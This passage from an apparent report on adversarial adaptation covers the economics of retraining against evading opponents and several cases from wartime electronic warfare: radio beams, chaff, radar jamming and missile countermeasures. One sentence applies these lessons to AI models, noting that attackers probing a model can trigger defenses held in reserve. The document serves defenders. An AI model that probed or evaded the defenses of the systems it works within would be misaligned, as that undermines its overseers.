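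Besbes and colleagues note that their analysis also covers an adversary that sees the learner's past actions before choosing the next cost function, as long as it stays within the budget. But opponents who defeat every fix use up a similar amount of the budget each round, so the total grows in proportion to time and the average excess never disappears. Hanneke and colleagues similarly proved that, for a simple class of linear filters, a method can guarantee that its mistakes will keep getting rarer only if the average drift shrinks to zero. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the budget to nonconvex losses, which are typical of neural networks, and also assumes that the average change shrinks to zero over time.

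The defender also has to guess the budget, and an opponent who holds evasions back encourages the defender to guess too low. In one of Besbes and colleagues' examples, the learner plans for a constant budget, but the true budget grows as T^(1/4). The learner's average excess then falls only as T^(−1/12), whereas it would fall as T^(−1/4) with the right budget. Ignoring constants, the average excess over 1,000 periods is 0.56 instead of 0.18.

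### When an update is worth its cost

Retraining may still help a defender a lot even if the defender can never catch up completely. This depends on how much computing, labelling and testing each update requires and how many new mistakes it introduces. The bounds above don't include these factors.

Suppose the loss from an ageing model grows steadily. It is zero just after an update and rises by k per day each day, so after n days the total loss is kn²/2. If an update costs c and the defender updates every n days, its average cost per day is

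c/n + kn/2.

The average cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, at n = √(2c/k). With c = 50 and k = 1, the best interval is 10 days and the average cost is 10 per day. Updating every 5 or every 20 days raises the average cost to 12.5 per day, only 25% more, so the defender loses little if the interval is somewhat wrong. If the drift is four times as fast, the best interval halves and the average cost doubles.

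Real drift is less regular. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) also adds up the cost of errors and the cost of retraining, but it forecasts how quickly each model will deteriorate. Its method fits a simple regression to the records of earlier models, predicts the accuracy of the current model and possible replacements, and retrains if doing so would lower a cautious estimate of the total cost. The paper compares this method with an older cost-based method and with drift detectors, which trigger retraining whenever the data appear to change, regardless of cost.

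One of the seven datasets covered electricity prices in New South Wales. When retraining cost almost as much as being wrong about everything for a whole period, the best schedule in hindsight was never to retrain. The new method retrained 0.1 times on average. A standard drift detector retrained once, and its total cost was 22% higher. When retraining cost a ninth as much, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average, while the new method retrained 2.5 times and cost 16% more than the best. Over the full range of retraining costs, the new method had the lowest total cost on six datasets. On the seventh, which covered flight delays, the older cost-based method had a slightly lower total.

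Regol and colleagues also derived a quick test of whether retraining could be worthwhile at all. Let α be the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of being wrong about everything for one period, and let g be the most that one more period of training data can change a model's expected error. Over T periods, the best schedule retrains at most T − √(α/g) times. With α = 0.9, g = 0.01 and T = 10, the limit is about 0.5, which is less than one retraining, so the defender should keep its model. The test rules out very little when an opponent suddenly switches evasion tactics, because a model trained just after the switch can be far better than one trained just before, which makes g large.

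Their method does not model an opponent who reacts, since it assumes that retraining does not affect the distribution of the data in any period. One dataset consists of real and fake Yelp reviews. The writers may well have reacted to Yelp's filters at the time, but the reviews were already recorded, so retraining in the experiment could not change them. On that dataset, the new method beat the older cost-based one by less than 0.1%.

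### When each update starts a new search

With an opponent who reacts, the timing problem changes. Suppose the opponent finds a new evasion a days after each update, where a is its adaptation time, and then causes a loss of L per day until the next update. If the defender updates every n days, with n at least a, its average cost per day is

(c + L(n − a)) / n = L + (c − La)/n.

If La is greater than c, the last term is negative and the defender does best to make n as small as possible, which means updating as soon as the evasion starts. Updating even earlier would only mean paying for updates more often. If La is less than c, every update costs more than it saves and the defender does best never to retrain. Unlike steady drift, this opponent leaves no reason to wait for some of the loss to build up. With c = 50 and L = 20, the average costs per day are:

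| Adaptation time a | Updating as soon as the evasion starts | Never updating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 | 20 |
| 5 days | 10 | 20 |
| 2.5 days | 20 | 20 |
| 2 days | 25 | 20 |

The table applies to fixes that work the moment an evasion starts. If the fix takes r days, the average daily cost is c/(a + r) plus L times the fraction of time the evasion works, r/(a + r). With a = 10 and r = 5, this raises the cost from 5 to 10 per day. The cost is still below L whenever La is greater than c, so a slow fix makes updating less valuable but does not change whether it is worthwhile.

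Never updating is the best choice only if the loss stays at 20 per day, but other opponents may copy an evasion that nobody fixes. If that raises the loss to 40 per day, La is 80 even with an opponent who adapts in two days, and updating at once costs 25 per day instead of 40. The model also omits that each update uses up one of an opponent's reserve evasions.

Retraining more often does not help against an opponent this fast unless the defender also makes updates cheaper or slows the opponent down. If the opponent's search takes two days and the loss is 20 per day, cutting the cost of an update from 50 to 20 lowers the average cost from 25 to 10 per day. Lengthening the search to five days also lowers it to 10. Guard classifiers are one way to make updates cheaper, and hiding the defender's responses, as Facebook did, can lengthen the search.

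## Radio beams, chaff and radar jamming in the Second World War

Military records from the Second World War give dates for some evasions and some of the defenders' responses. No theorem gives the time that real opponents and defenders need to make these moves. In 1940 and 1941, British engineers used countermeasures (ways to blind, deceive or confuse enemy equipment) against the radio beams that guided German bombers to British cities. From 1943, British and American bombers used countermeasures against the radars that defended Germany.

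### Knickebein

On the night of 21 June 1940, a British aircraft flying north from Huntingdonshire picked up radio dashes at about 30 megahertz. Roughly twenty miles further on, the dashes merged into a continuous note. According to *The Blitz*, a chapter of the Royal Air Force's official history, the aircraft had found a beam less than half a mile wide that ran from western Germany over Derby, where Rolls-Royce built aircraft engines.

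The beam belonged to a system called Knickebein ("crooked leg"), which worked like the radio aids pilots used to land in fog. A transmitter sent dots to one side of a line and dashes to the other. Along the line, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes, so a pilot on course heard a steady note. A second beam crossed the first near the target and signalled when to release the bombs. The system was accurate to about a square mile, which was enough to hit a city.

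Every German bomber could use Knickebein because the receiver was its ordinary landing set. British technicians examined a set from a shot-down bomber and found it far more sensitive than landing required. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, combined this with evidence from captured aircrew and concluded that the Germans had a bombing beam. A leading radio expert objected that such short waves would not bend far enough round the earth to reach England. The objection nearly stopped a flight to search for the beam, but Churchill ordered it to go ahead.

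Mass night bombing began on 7 September, eleven weeks after the flight. By then the British had jammers made from hospital heat-treatment machines, as well as transmitters that could widen a beam or add a false crossing point. By November, German pilots thoroughly distrusted Knickebein. Experienced crews could fly through the interference, but few wanted to follow a course that the defenders obviously knew. The British fighters patrolling the beams shot nothing down, but the thought of them put crews off further.

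Knickebein was therefore in large-scale use for about two months. *The Blitz* estimates that decoy airfields and fires drew about 5% of the German effort and that jamming diverted "a great deal more", without giving a figure.

### X-Gerät and Coventry

The Germans already had a more accurate system, X-Gerät, but only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had the equipment. X-Gerät worked at about 60 megahertz, and the higher frequency allowed a much narrower beam. Three other beams crossed the main one. The first warned the crew that the target was near. The second, 10 km before the release point, started a clock, and the third, 5 km before it, sent the clock's hand back towards zero. A bomber flying at constant speed takes the same time to cover each 5 km, so the hand reached zero at the release point and the bombs dropped automatically.

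On 14 November 1940, about a dozen of the unit's aircraft set fire to Coventry, and the rest of the 437 aircraft in the raid bombed the fires. British intelligence had known for at least two days that Coventry was a target, but the warning was of little use without a working jammer.

*The Blitz* explains that Britain at first had no jammers for X-Gerät's frequencies. The first attempts to jam it also used the wrong audio tone, 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000. A listener in a noisy aircraft could hardly have told the two apart, but X-Gerät had a filter that blocked everything except the correct tone. The British discovered this from a bomber that crashed on the Dorset coast on 6 November. They corrected the jammers too late for Coventry but in time for a raid on Birmingham on 19 November, 13 days after the crash.

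The correction may have achieved little at first. *The Blitz* records three nights of heavy raids on Birmingham that week, and Kampfgruppe 100 led a destructive fire raid on London on 29 December. But by early 1941 the Germans were worried enough about jamming to change their routine. They had been setting up the beams on the afternoon before a raid, which gave the British hours to find them. Now they waited to set them up until the bombers were crossing the coast, and sometimes pointed a beam at a false target beforehand. This gave the British less warning but also made the beams less effective for the German crews.

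### Y-Gerät and the end of the contest

The third system, Y-Gerät, used one beam and a radio on the bomber that sent the ground station's signal back. The ground station calculated the bomber's distance from the delay and radioed corrections to the pilot. Jones had guessed that the system had a single beam because its code name, Wotan, referred to a one-eyed god. He was right by luck, since X-Gerät, which used several beams, turned out to have the code name "Wotan I".

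Y-Gerät worked at 45 megahertz, a frequency that the BBC's idle television transmitter in London could also use. From the first night of operations, the British used this transmitter to rebroadcast the bombers' replies, which made the German distance measurements wrong. They started at low power and raised it over later nights. German aircrews blamed the ground stations for bad signals, while ground staff blamed loose connections in the aircraft. By the time the German air force recognised the jamming, it had lost confidence in radio navigation over Britain.

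The contest ended in May 1941, when the Luftwaffe moved most of its effort east for the invasion of the Soviet Union. By then its bomber losses had also risen, from under 1% of sorties in the previous autumn to about 3.5%, largely because ground radar stations had begun to guide British night fighters to the bombers. The contest ended too early to show whether Germany would have found a fourth system that worked, or how long that would have taken.

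### Why Britain held back Window

Over Germany, the deployed system was the Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and night fighters against bombers trying to evade detection. It sent out radio pulses and displayed the echoes, but it could not tell one small object from another. *Electronics Warfare* (1945), by the US Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, explains that metal strips cut to suit a radar's wavelength return such a strong echo that a bundle weighing less than two ounces can look like a bomber.

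In February 1942, British paratroopers raided Bruneval on the French coast and brought back parts of a German Würzburg radar. These parts and later reconnaissance showed that all German radars operated within at most three frequency ranges. In the same year, Joan Curran, a British radar researcher, tested foil strips for jamming radar and found that they worked. The British called the strips "Window", and the general term is now chaff. The strips were 27 cm long, half the Würzburg's wavelength.

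But the Royal Air Force held Window back for more than a year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* recounts. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned that the Luftwaffe would copy the foil and use it to bomb Britain again. The commanders of Britain's fighters and anti-aircraft guns, who also relied on radar, opposed its use until July 1943. By then they expected new radars with much shorter wavelengths to cope with German foil.

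Like Britain, Germany had discovered that foil could jam radar and feared that its enemy would learn of it. *The Radar Eye Blinded* (Kuehl, 1992) describes how Britain secretly developed the foil for use, while Germany banned further work on it in case the British found out. The ban kept the secret but left German radar crews with no countermeasure when Britain used the foil.

### Hamburg and the German recovery

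Britain first used Window against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Each of the 791 bombers dropped a bundle of 2,000 strips every minute, according to TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told*. Radar-controlled searchlights waved aimlessly, and the British overheard a German controller complain that he could not follow any of the bombers. The raids over the next ten days killed about 40,000 people.

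Most of the loss figures below come from *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, another chapter of the British official history, and from the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*. The first two rows predate Window.

| Date | Target | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | All targets | – | – | 4.1% |
| 5 March 1943 | Essen | 442 | 14 | 3.2% |
| 24 July 1943 | Hamburg, first raid | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
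| 25 July 1943 | Essen | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
| 24 July – 2 August 1943 | Hamburg, all four raids | 3,095 | 87 | 2.8% |
| 31 August 1943 | Berlin | 622 | 47 | 7.6% |
| 3 September 1943 | Berlin | 320 | about 20 | 6.3% |

The behaviour of the searchlights and controllers is better evidence that Window blinded the radars than the loss rates are. The loss rate in the first Hamburg raid was little more than a third of the 1942 average. But the bombers that attacked Essen the next night also dropped Window (Northlincsweb, *103 Squadron RAF*), and they suffered slightly heavier losses than the force that attacked the city in March without it. In the last Hamburg raid, 30 bombers were lost in violent thunderstorms, and one pilot saw another aircraft break up in a flash of lightning.

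The Germans first recovered by changing tactics, without having to repair their radars. In a tactic called "Wild Boar", fighters gathered over the target and looked for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights. Ground controllers also sent fighters to wherever the foil was thickest, since that was where the bombers were. One crew that tried Wild Boar over Berlin in late August, about a month after Hamburg, reported seeing some twenty bombers in a short time. On 31 August, German aircraft dropped white flares from above to light up the bombers.

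The losses over Berlin suggest, but do not prove, that the defenders had recovered within about six weeks. Berlin was much further away than Hamburg, so the bombers spent longer over defended territory. Seventeen of the 47 aircraft lost on 31 August were Stirlings, an outdated type with a loss rate of 16% that night. The British left Stirlings out of the next raid, which may be part of the reason the loss rate fell. Crews' experience also affected losses. A British study quoted in the Government of Canada's history attributed much of a rise in losses among Canadian Wellington bombers earlier that year to an influx of new crews.

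These differences in loss rates compounded over many missions. A crew that flew thirty missions with the same risk each time would have a 64% chance of surviving them all at a loss rate of 1.5%, 28% at 4.1% and 9% at 7.6%.

### Würzlaus and Carpet

German engineers also tried to make the Würzburg usable again. A device called Würzlaus, which they began fitting in the weeks after Hamburg, separated moving aircraft from nearly stationary foil. It and similar devices used the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of an echo when the object moves towards or away from the radar. For a speed v along the line to the radar and a wavelength λ, the change is

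2v / λ.

The Würzburg's wavelength was about 0.54 metres, so an aircraft approaching at 100 metres per second shifted the frequency of its echo by about 370 hertz. Foil drifting on a wind of 10 metres per second shifted it by only 37 hertz. One of the best German devices accepted only shifts between 200 and 700 hertz, or speeds of about 54 to 190 metres per second. An aircraft flying across the radar's line of sight produced almost no shift, so a filter like this would have removed its echo along with the foil's.

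Few radar crews received that device. By January 1945 Germany had ordered 1,000 but had only 40 to 50 in use, while about 4,000 Würzburg-type radars were in service. Most of the response time was spent on production and installation.

By then the Würzburgs also faced Carpet, an American jammer that covered a radar's echoes with radio noise. American bombers attacked by day, when German gunners could aim by eye in clear weather, so Carpet mattered most in cloud and haze. Its first major test came in four raids between 8 and 14 October 1943. Kuehl reports that groups with Carpet lost 14 aircraft in 186 sorties (7.5%), while groups without it lost 134 in 1,066 (12.6%).

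That difference probably overstates the jammer's effect. German fighters caused most of the losses at that time, and Carpet did nothing against them. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if each aircraft's fate were independent, and more often than that when aircraft in the same formation share many risks. Damage from anti-aircraft fire is a better measure. On the first of the four raids, it was 15% lower in the division with about 40 Carpet-equipped aircraft than in a division with none.

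In December 1943 the Americans added Window, which made the German engineers' task much harder. They could escape Carpet by changing a radar's frequency and Window by filtering out objects that hardly moved. But they had difficulty using both fixes at once, and either one alone left the radar vulnerable to the other countermeasure. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy counted 13 anti-jamming devices in service and another 19 in development at the end of the war. An average of about 4,000 German engineers worked on such devices, roughly ten times as many as the Americans had working on countermeasures. The effort took engineers away from newer radars with much shorter wavelengths, which might have made the Würzburg unnecessary.

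The board acknowledged that loss rates were poor evidence because no two raids were flown under the same conditions. After the war, Allied officers and scientists questioned German commanders and radar operators, and the board concluded that countermeasures had cut the effectiveness of radar-directed fire to 25% of normal. From this it calculated that countermeasures had saved about 450 American bombers based in England between September 1944 and May 1945. The England-based force lost 150 bombers to anti-aircraft fire on missions flown through cloud, and at four times that rate it would have lost 600. The calculation assumes that losses rise in direct proportion to the guns' effectiveness, and it comes from an official body reporting on its own side's programme.

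### Fixed parameters and captured equipment

Every successful countermeasure exploited something the other side could not easily change. A strip of foil works only near the wavelength it was cut for, so Window depended on thousands of radars using similar wavelengths. Germany had settled on a few types of radar early in the war, then almost stopped developing new ones for two years after the fall of France because it expected a short war. Having few types made the radars easier to build and staff, but it also meant that one length of foil could blind many of them.

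By 1944 the Germans had at least 12 types of radar along the coast where the Allies planned to invade. The Allies decided to bomb as many of the stations as they could and jam the rest. The variety of radars made any single countermeasure less useful, but the network was still vulnerable.

Captured equipment saved the attackers much of the work of finding which parameter to exploit. The parts from Bruneval showed the British how the Würzburg worked, and the crashed bomber in Dorset let them correct a mistake they might not have found by listening. But this knowledge helps only a side that can act on it. In January 1943 the Germans recovered one of the new short-wavelength radars from a crashed Allied bomber, yet they were too busy keeping the Würzburgs usable to adapt it for their guns in time.

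A radar also reveals its frequency whenever it transmits. By early 1945, American crews were listening to German signals and resetting many of their jammers every week. This required no new hardware, while a German crew might wait more than a year for a new filter. Similar contests followed between radar-guided missiles and jammers over Vietnam and the Middle East.

### Keeping a countermeasure in reserve

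Window worked so well at Hamburg partly because German radar crews had not practised against it. That advantage ended with the first use, which left foil strips all over the ground for anyone to pick up. Germany used its own foil in a raid on 7 October, 75 days after Hamburg. The British interference with Y-Gerät stayed secret longer because it looked like faulty equipment. Using a countermeasure for the first time therefore reveals it only if the other side can recognise what has happened.

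A countermeasure held in reserve keeps its value only while the other side fails to prepare for it. The German ban on research protected Window, since Germany knew about foil before Hamburg and British secrecy alone would not have been enough. If German engineers had built filters in 1942, the British would have gained much less by waiting.

Each month of delay also meant losing bombers that Window could have saved. At the 1942 loss rate, Britain would have lost about 127 bombers in the four Hamburg raids instead of 87, though the difference is only a rough guide to what Window saved. The delay gave Britain time to build radars that could cope with German foil. When German bombers did use foil against London in early 1944, there were few of them and British night fighters often found them anyway. The fear of retaliation looks exaggerated in hindsight, although in 1942 Germany had more bombers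 to spare and Britain had fewer of the new radars.

An opponent can sometimes discover a defense held in reserve by provoking its use. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, an American officer flying off Italy jammed three German early-warning radars. German coastal radars, which normally watched only for ships, then turned to follow the aircraft. The Allies learned that they would have to jam both kinds of radar during the invasion. A developer who keeps a defense for an AI model in reserve faces the same risk if attackers can trigger it by probing the model for weaknesses.

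The decision to release a reserve also depends on monitoring. In April 1942 the Luftwaffe began bombing smaller British cities with a version of X-Gerät that used a tone too high for people to hear. British intelligence had given about six weeks' warning and the jammers were ready, but their operators had orders to wait until listening stations confirmed that the new tone was in use. The stations' receivers could not detect it. Once technicians corrected the receivers and jamming began, the share of bombs on target fell from 50% to 13%. Jones estimated that about 400 people had died because of the delay.

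## Missiles and jamming over Vietnam and the Middle East

On 24 July 1965, a Soviet-built SA-2 missile exploded among four American fighters north-west of Hanoi, destroying one and damaging the other three. No surface-to-air missile had shot down an aircraft in a major campaign before, according to Barker's *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel* (1994). The Soviet Union had paraded the missile in Moscow in 1957, and by 1962 the US Air Force had equipment to protect its heavy bombers from it. Most fighters had no such protection because, as Dickson explains in *Electronic Warfare in Vietnam* (1987), their pilots trusted speed and agility instead. In this case, the missile and its radar were the deployed system, and American aircrews were the opponents trying to get past it.

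### How the SA-2 worked and how aircraft evaded it

The SA-2 missile relied on guidance from the ground. A radar that NATO called Fan Song tracked both the target aircraft and the missile, and the launch site steered the missile by radio. A shot could fail if the radar lost the aircraft or if the missile could not turn sharply enough.

Soviet engineers had designed the SA-2 to hit bombers flying high and straight. *Archie to SAM* (Werrell, 2005) describes how fighter pilots exploited this. A pilot who saw the missile coming dived towards it, waited for it to change direction, and then pulled up too sharply for it to follow. Pilots avoided flying just above cloud because they needed to see the missile early enough to do this. Later they also had receivers that picked up the radar's signal and warned them with a light and a sound. As the number of radars grew, the receivers produced too many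 warnings to be useful. In December 1966 the commander of the Seventh Air Force complained that his pilots could not tell which missile site threatened them.

Jammers interfered with the radar's measurements. Van Nederveen (2000), in *Sparks Over Vietnam*, distinguishes several methods. Spot jamming drowns out a single frequency with a stronger signal, while barrage jamming covers a whole band. Deception jamming creates a false target on the radar screen but requires detailed knowledge of the radar's frequencies. The Air Force at first relied on EB-66 jamming aircraft that accompanied the bombers, but by August 1965 the defenses had forced the EB-66s to stay at a distance, where their jamming was weaker.

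The alternative was to hang a jammer in a pod under each fighter. The Air Force had tried some pods that spring, but they vibrated in flight and their jamming was ineffective. It requested better ones on 16 August 1965, less than a month after the first loss. The new pods entered combat in January 1967, and the Air Force needed about another six months to get enough of them. This was quick, since procurement then normally took three to five years. The pods worked best when at least four aircraft flew together in formation. They let fighters fly at 10,000 to 17,000 feet, above the reach of light and medium guns. However, bombing from that height was less accurate, and enemy fighters could attack the tight formations more easily.

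The Americans also attacked the radars directly. From November 1965, two-seat fighters called Wild Weasels used receivers to find the radars and led other aircraft to bomb them. In spring 1966, aircrews began firing the Shrike, a missile that homed on a radar's signal.

### The missile crews' replies

North Vietnamese crews soon learned to coordinate several radars and keep each on only briefly, which gave a Shrike less time to find any one of them. Sometimes they switched a radar on to provoke a launch, then off before the missile arrived. The share of Shrikes that hit their targets fell from 28% in 1966 to 18% in the first quarter of 1967. A Shrike that missed could still protect aircraft, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles. In March 1968 the Americans introduced a larger missile that could keep flying towards the source of the last signal after the radar stopped transmitting.

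When jamming pods hid an aircraft's radar echo, missile crews aimed at the jamming signal instead. The signal gave them the aircraft's direction but not its distance, so their shots were less accurate. In autumn 1967, less than a year after the pods entered combat, the crews also began aiming by eye when visibility was good, as German gunners had done.

The missile crews nevertheless needed more and more shots to bring down an aircraft. The table's figures up to 1968 are Werrell's, and the 1972 figure is calculated from Dickson's count of 4,244 missiles fired and 49 aircraft shot down. The United States did little bombing in the north between 1968 and 1972.

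| Year | SA-2s fired per aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| 1965 | almost 18 |
| 1966 | 35 |
| 1967 | 57 |
| 1968 | 107 |
| 1972 | 87 |

The 1968 figure of 107 missiles per aircraft is the least certain, because it rests on only three aircraft and 322 missiles. With so few hits, a true figure anywhere from about 40 to 500 could have produced that result by chance. Werrell's totals for the two bombing campaigns of 1972 give 60 and 71 missiles per aircraft, so the missiles had probably stopped getting less effective by then.

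As the success rate per missile fell, the North Vietnamese fired more missiles, from about 30 a month in the first 11 months of the air campaign to 270 a month between July 1966 and October 1967. At the rates in the table, American losses to missiles rose from fewer than two aircraft a month to about five. Missiles caused only 19% of American aircraft losses over North Vietnam, but they also forced aircraft to fly lower, within range of the guns that caused 72%.

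The overall trend in American losses is also uncertain. White (2014), in *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker*, calculates that the United States lost one aircraft per 591 flights in 1967 and one per 777 in the main campaign of 1972. White also cites an earlier estimate in which the loss rate rose from one per 650 flights to one per 555.

### Comparing the Air Force and the Navy in 1967

The Air Force adopted jamming pods in 1967 and the Navy did not, so comparing their losses provides a rough natural experiment. In one heavily defended area of North Vietnam, the Air Force lost five aircraft in the first nine months of that year, while the Navy lost about 20.

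Werrell does not say whether these are losses to missiles or to all causes. They are probably losses to missiles, because Werrell attributes about 16% of the Air Force's losses there to missiles, and if the five were losses to all causes, that would be less than one aircraft. If so, the Air Force lost about 31 aircraft in the area altogether. Missiles had caused half of its losses there a year earlier, and they still caused about half of the Navy's. The change within the Air Force is better evidence for the pods than the difference between the services, because it compares the same service at two times.

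The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both services had faced the same risk and each loss were independent, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 20 would occur about one time in 250. But Werrell does not report how many flights each service made. The Navy would have had to fly about four times as often in the area, or take proportionally greater risks, to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely because, if the reading above is right, the Navy lost about 20 aircraft to guns and fighters, while the Air Force lost 26.

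Other changes in the Air Force may partly explain why missiles caused a smaller share of losses. Better Wild Weasels arrived in summer 1966, and late that year aircrews began dropping cluster bombs on the defenses. That share would also have fallen if enemy fighters had shot down more aircraft, which the tight formations made easier.

Dickson reports that Navy aircraft already carried the ALQ-51, a deception jammer that could force Fan Song's operators to track by hand, so the comparison is between two kinds of jamming. Air Force reconnaissance aircraft provide a closer test. The RF-101 carried the Navy's deception jammer, while the newer RF-4C used noise jamming. When both flew over the same area, missile crews fired more often at the RF-101. It drew 72% of missiles in June 1967, presumably counting only those fired at reconnaissance aircraft.

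This supports the case for noise jamming but also raises a problem for the main comparison. If missile crews preferred targets they could see clearly, the Air Force's pods may have diverted missiles towards Navy aircraft. The Navy's losses would then overstate what the Air Force would have lost without pods, and giving everyone pods would have saved fewer aircraft than the figures suggest.

### Repeated routes in December 1972

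In December 1972 the United States sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi. On the first three nights they flew the same route at the same altitudes and made the same sharp turn after bombing. Drenkowski and Grau, in *Patterns and Predictability*, trace the turn to procedures for escaping the blast of a nuclear bomb. The turn served little purpose in a conventional raid, and it tilted the bombers' jamming antennas away from the defenses below.

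The missile crews learned to fire salvos at the point where the bombers turned and to use radar guidance only for the last five to ten seconds. They also guided some missiles with a gun radar on a frequency band that the bombers could neither detect nor jam. The Americans lost three B-52s on the first night, none on the second and six on the third, when the loss rate was 6.8%.

The Air Force then varied its timing, headings and altitudes. On 26 December, it sent 120 bombers by various routes to attack several cities within 15 minutes, and lost two (1.7%). A Soviet general who directed the advisers to North Vietnam's air defenses later wrote that the Americans' fixed patterns had helped the defenders detect and oppose them. The general relied partly on North Vietnamese accounts, which exaggerated American losses.

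Repeated routes, outdated jammers on some bombers and displaced chaff all contributed to the early losses. Chaff, the foil that Britain had called Window in 1943, still hid aircraft from radar, but on the third night the wind blew it out of place. Only four of the 27 groups of bombers had its protection when they dropped their bombs. The Air Force then spread chaff over a wider area, which raised the share of bombers protected at bomb release from 15% to 85%. It also spent three nights attacking targets away from central Hanoi. By 29 December the North Vietnamese had run out of missiles, so the lack of losses on the last two nights is weak evidence that the new tactics worked.

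The Air Force responded much faster to the gun radar than it had to the SA-2 in 1965. It installed jammers for the new band, and a suitable version of the Shrike arrived on 27 December, nine days after the first raid. It could now adapt weapons it already had, whereas in 1965 its fighters had no working jamming pods.

The SA-2 was still dangerous after more than seven years of countermeasures. On 3 January 1973, one shot down a B-52 despite heavy jamming and attacks on the defenses, as Young recounts in *Eagles, Ravens, and Other Birds of Prey* (2018).

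### The SA-6 in 1973

In the Middle East, a new threat defeated Israel's deployed jammers. Israel received American jamming pods in January 1970, while fighting Egypt along the Suez Canal. Within three months it had destroyed three-quarters of Egypt's early-warning radars. At one point the Israeli air force removed jamming equipment from its aircraft to make them faster and more manoeuvrable.

Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973 with a newer Soviet missile, the SA-6. Its radar used frequencies outside the range of Israel's jammers and changed them rapidly. The missile flew at more than twice the speed of sound, left little smoke for a pilot to see, and could hit low-flying aircraft. Its launchers and radar were on vehicles, so it could move with the army. Western observers had seen the SA-6 in 1967, but nobody had seen it in combat.

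According to Werrell, Israel lost perhaps 50 aircraft on the Suez front in the first three days, and 78 to 90 on all fronts in the first week. That was most of the roughly 107 it lost in combat during the whole war. The Israeli air force briefly stopped flying within 10 to 15 miles of the canal, but the army urgently needed air support, so the air force could not wait for new jammers.

The SA-6 did not cause all of these losses. A US Army study attributed 31 of Israel's losses to guns and 40 to missiles other than the small, shoulder-fired SA-7, and some of those missiles were older types. The SA-6 also forced aircraft to fly lower, towards the guns, which included the ZSU-23-4, a radar-guided gun that was also new to the Israelis. The effects of the new frequencies are therefore hard to separate from those of a dense mixture of weapons.

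Israel lost aircraft on just over 1% of its flights in the 1973 war, compared with 4% in 1967. But the 1973 figure is an average over the whole war, including the days after Israel had destroyed many missile sites, so the rate could have been much higher at the start. Even at a low loss rate, a small air force can run out of aircraft if it has to fly constantly.

Israel recovered within about two weeks, mostly by destroying missile batteries rather than by adapting its jammers. Pilots carried chaff in their speed brakes, helicopter crews warned them of launches, and the United States supplied better pods. Aircraft dived steeply onto SA-6 sites because the missiles flew at a low angle after launch. Over four days they destroyed half of Syria's missile batteries, while Syria ran short of SA-6s. On the Egyptian front, Israeli tanks crossed the canal and overran missile sites. According to one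 account, a single armoured division destroyed 34 batteries.

### Decoy drones over the Bekaa Valley

In 1981 Syria moved 19 missile batteries, including SA-6s, into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israel attacked them on 9 June 1982. To find out which frequencies to jam, it sent drones ahead of the strike, and the Syrians turned on their radars to track the drones. Israeli aircraft recorded the radars' locations and frequencies and relayed them to the attacking force, which tuned its jammers and aimed its missiles accordingly.

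Israel destroyed 17 batteries that day and badly damaged two others. It destroyed 11 more the next day, after Syria had sent replacements. Israel lost between three and six aircraft in the whole campaign.

Missile crews could not guide their missiles without revealing their radars, and the drones exploited this. The North Vietnamese had faced the same problem and managed it by transmitting only briefly. The Syrians responded to decoys, which gave Israel the information it needed just before the strike.

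The drones were only part of the operation. Israeli commandos destroyed a control center shortly before the air attack, and artillery fired on the defenses. The Syrians had not dug in their batteries, had placed their radars badly, and had used smoke screens that made the sites easier to find. The result does not show how well the drones would have worked against more careful crews.

### Flares that stopped working in 1983

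The SA-7 homed in on the heat of an aircraft's engine, so radar jamming had no effect on it. North Vietnam first used it in 1972. American crews soon found that they could sometimes divert it by dropping the flares they carried for lighting the ground, and a few months later their gunships received flare dispensers. But by the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the SA-7 had a filter intended to distinguish an engine from a flare.

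In December 1983 the US Navy sent 28 aircraft against Syrian positions in Lebanon, using tactics from Vietnam. They came in at 20,000 feet, descended to 3,000 feet to attack, and released many flares. The flares had little effect on the Syrians' SA-7 and related SA-9 missiles, whose makers had modified them to ignore flares. The Syrians fired 40 to 50 missiles, which shot down two aircraft and damaged a third.

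In Vietnam, the North Vietnamese needed 135 SA-7s to bring down one F-4, a fast jet, and 10 for each slow aeroplane. The Syrians needed 20 to 25 missiles for each of the two aircraft they shot down. Two losses are too few for a reliable rate, and the aircraft and some of the missiles were different, but the comparison fits the view that the flares had failed. The Navy blamed the modified missiles, while the Israelis blamed American planning, tactics and inexperience. Both could be right, since the modified missiles would have done less harm if the aircraft had stayed higher.

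When the United States bombed Libya in 1986, its planners chose to attack at night, partly to avoid SA-7s. This made the attack less dependent on flares.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

The SA-2 became less effective over several years, while Israel's jammers and the Navy's flares failed the first time they faced a changed threat. Sudden failure better describes what happens when a fixed system faces a new threat. For example, a jammer that does not cover a radar's frequency cannot jam it at all, however well it works against other radars.

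The SA-2 declined more slowly partly because its crews kept changing how they used it, and optical aiming let them track aircraft without radar. The Americans also introduced their countermeasures over several years, so some aircraft had better protection than others.

The missile's average effectiveness against such a mixture can fall gradually even if it fails abruptly against each newly protected aircraft. In a hypothetical example, crews need 18 missiles to shoot down an unprotected aircraft and 180 to shoot down a protected one. If they fire half their missiles at protected aircraft, they need an average of 33 missiles for each aircraft shot down. If they fire 75% at protected aircraft, they need 55, and at 92% they need about 105. These figures are close to those for 1966, 1967 and 1968, although the real causes were more varied.

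A defender who tracks only the overall success rate would therefore see a gradual decline and might put off responding. With separate figures for each type of target, the defender could learn much earlier that the system had almost stopped working against some of them. Similarly, a spam filter's average miss rate may rise slowly while one group of senders gets nearly everything through.

Israel's jammers had worked well against older radars, so past results would have given it little warning in 1973. Comparing the frequencies its jammers covered with those enemy radars used could have revealed the gap, but only if someone had first recorded the SA-6's signals. Preparing for a new radar therefore requires collecting its signals and getting new settings to aircraft quickly. Armed forces later organised this work as reprogramming.

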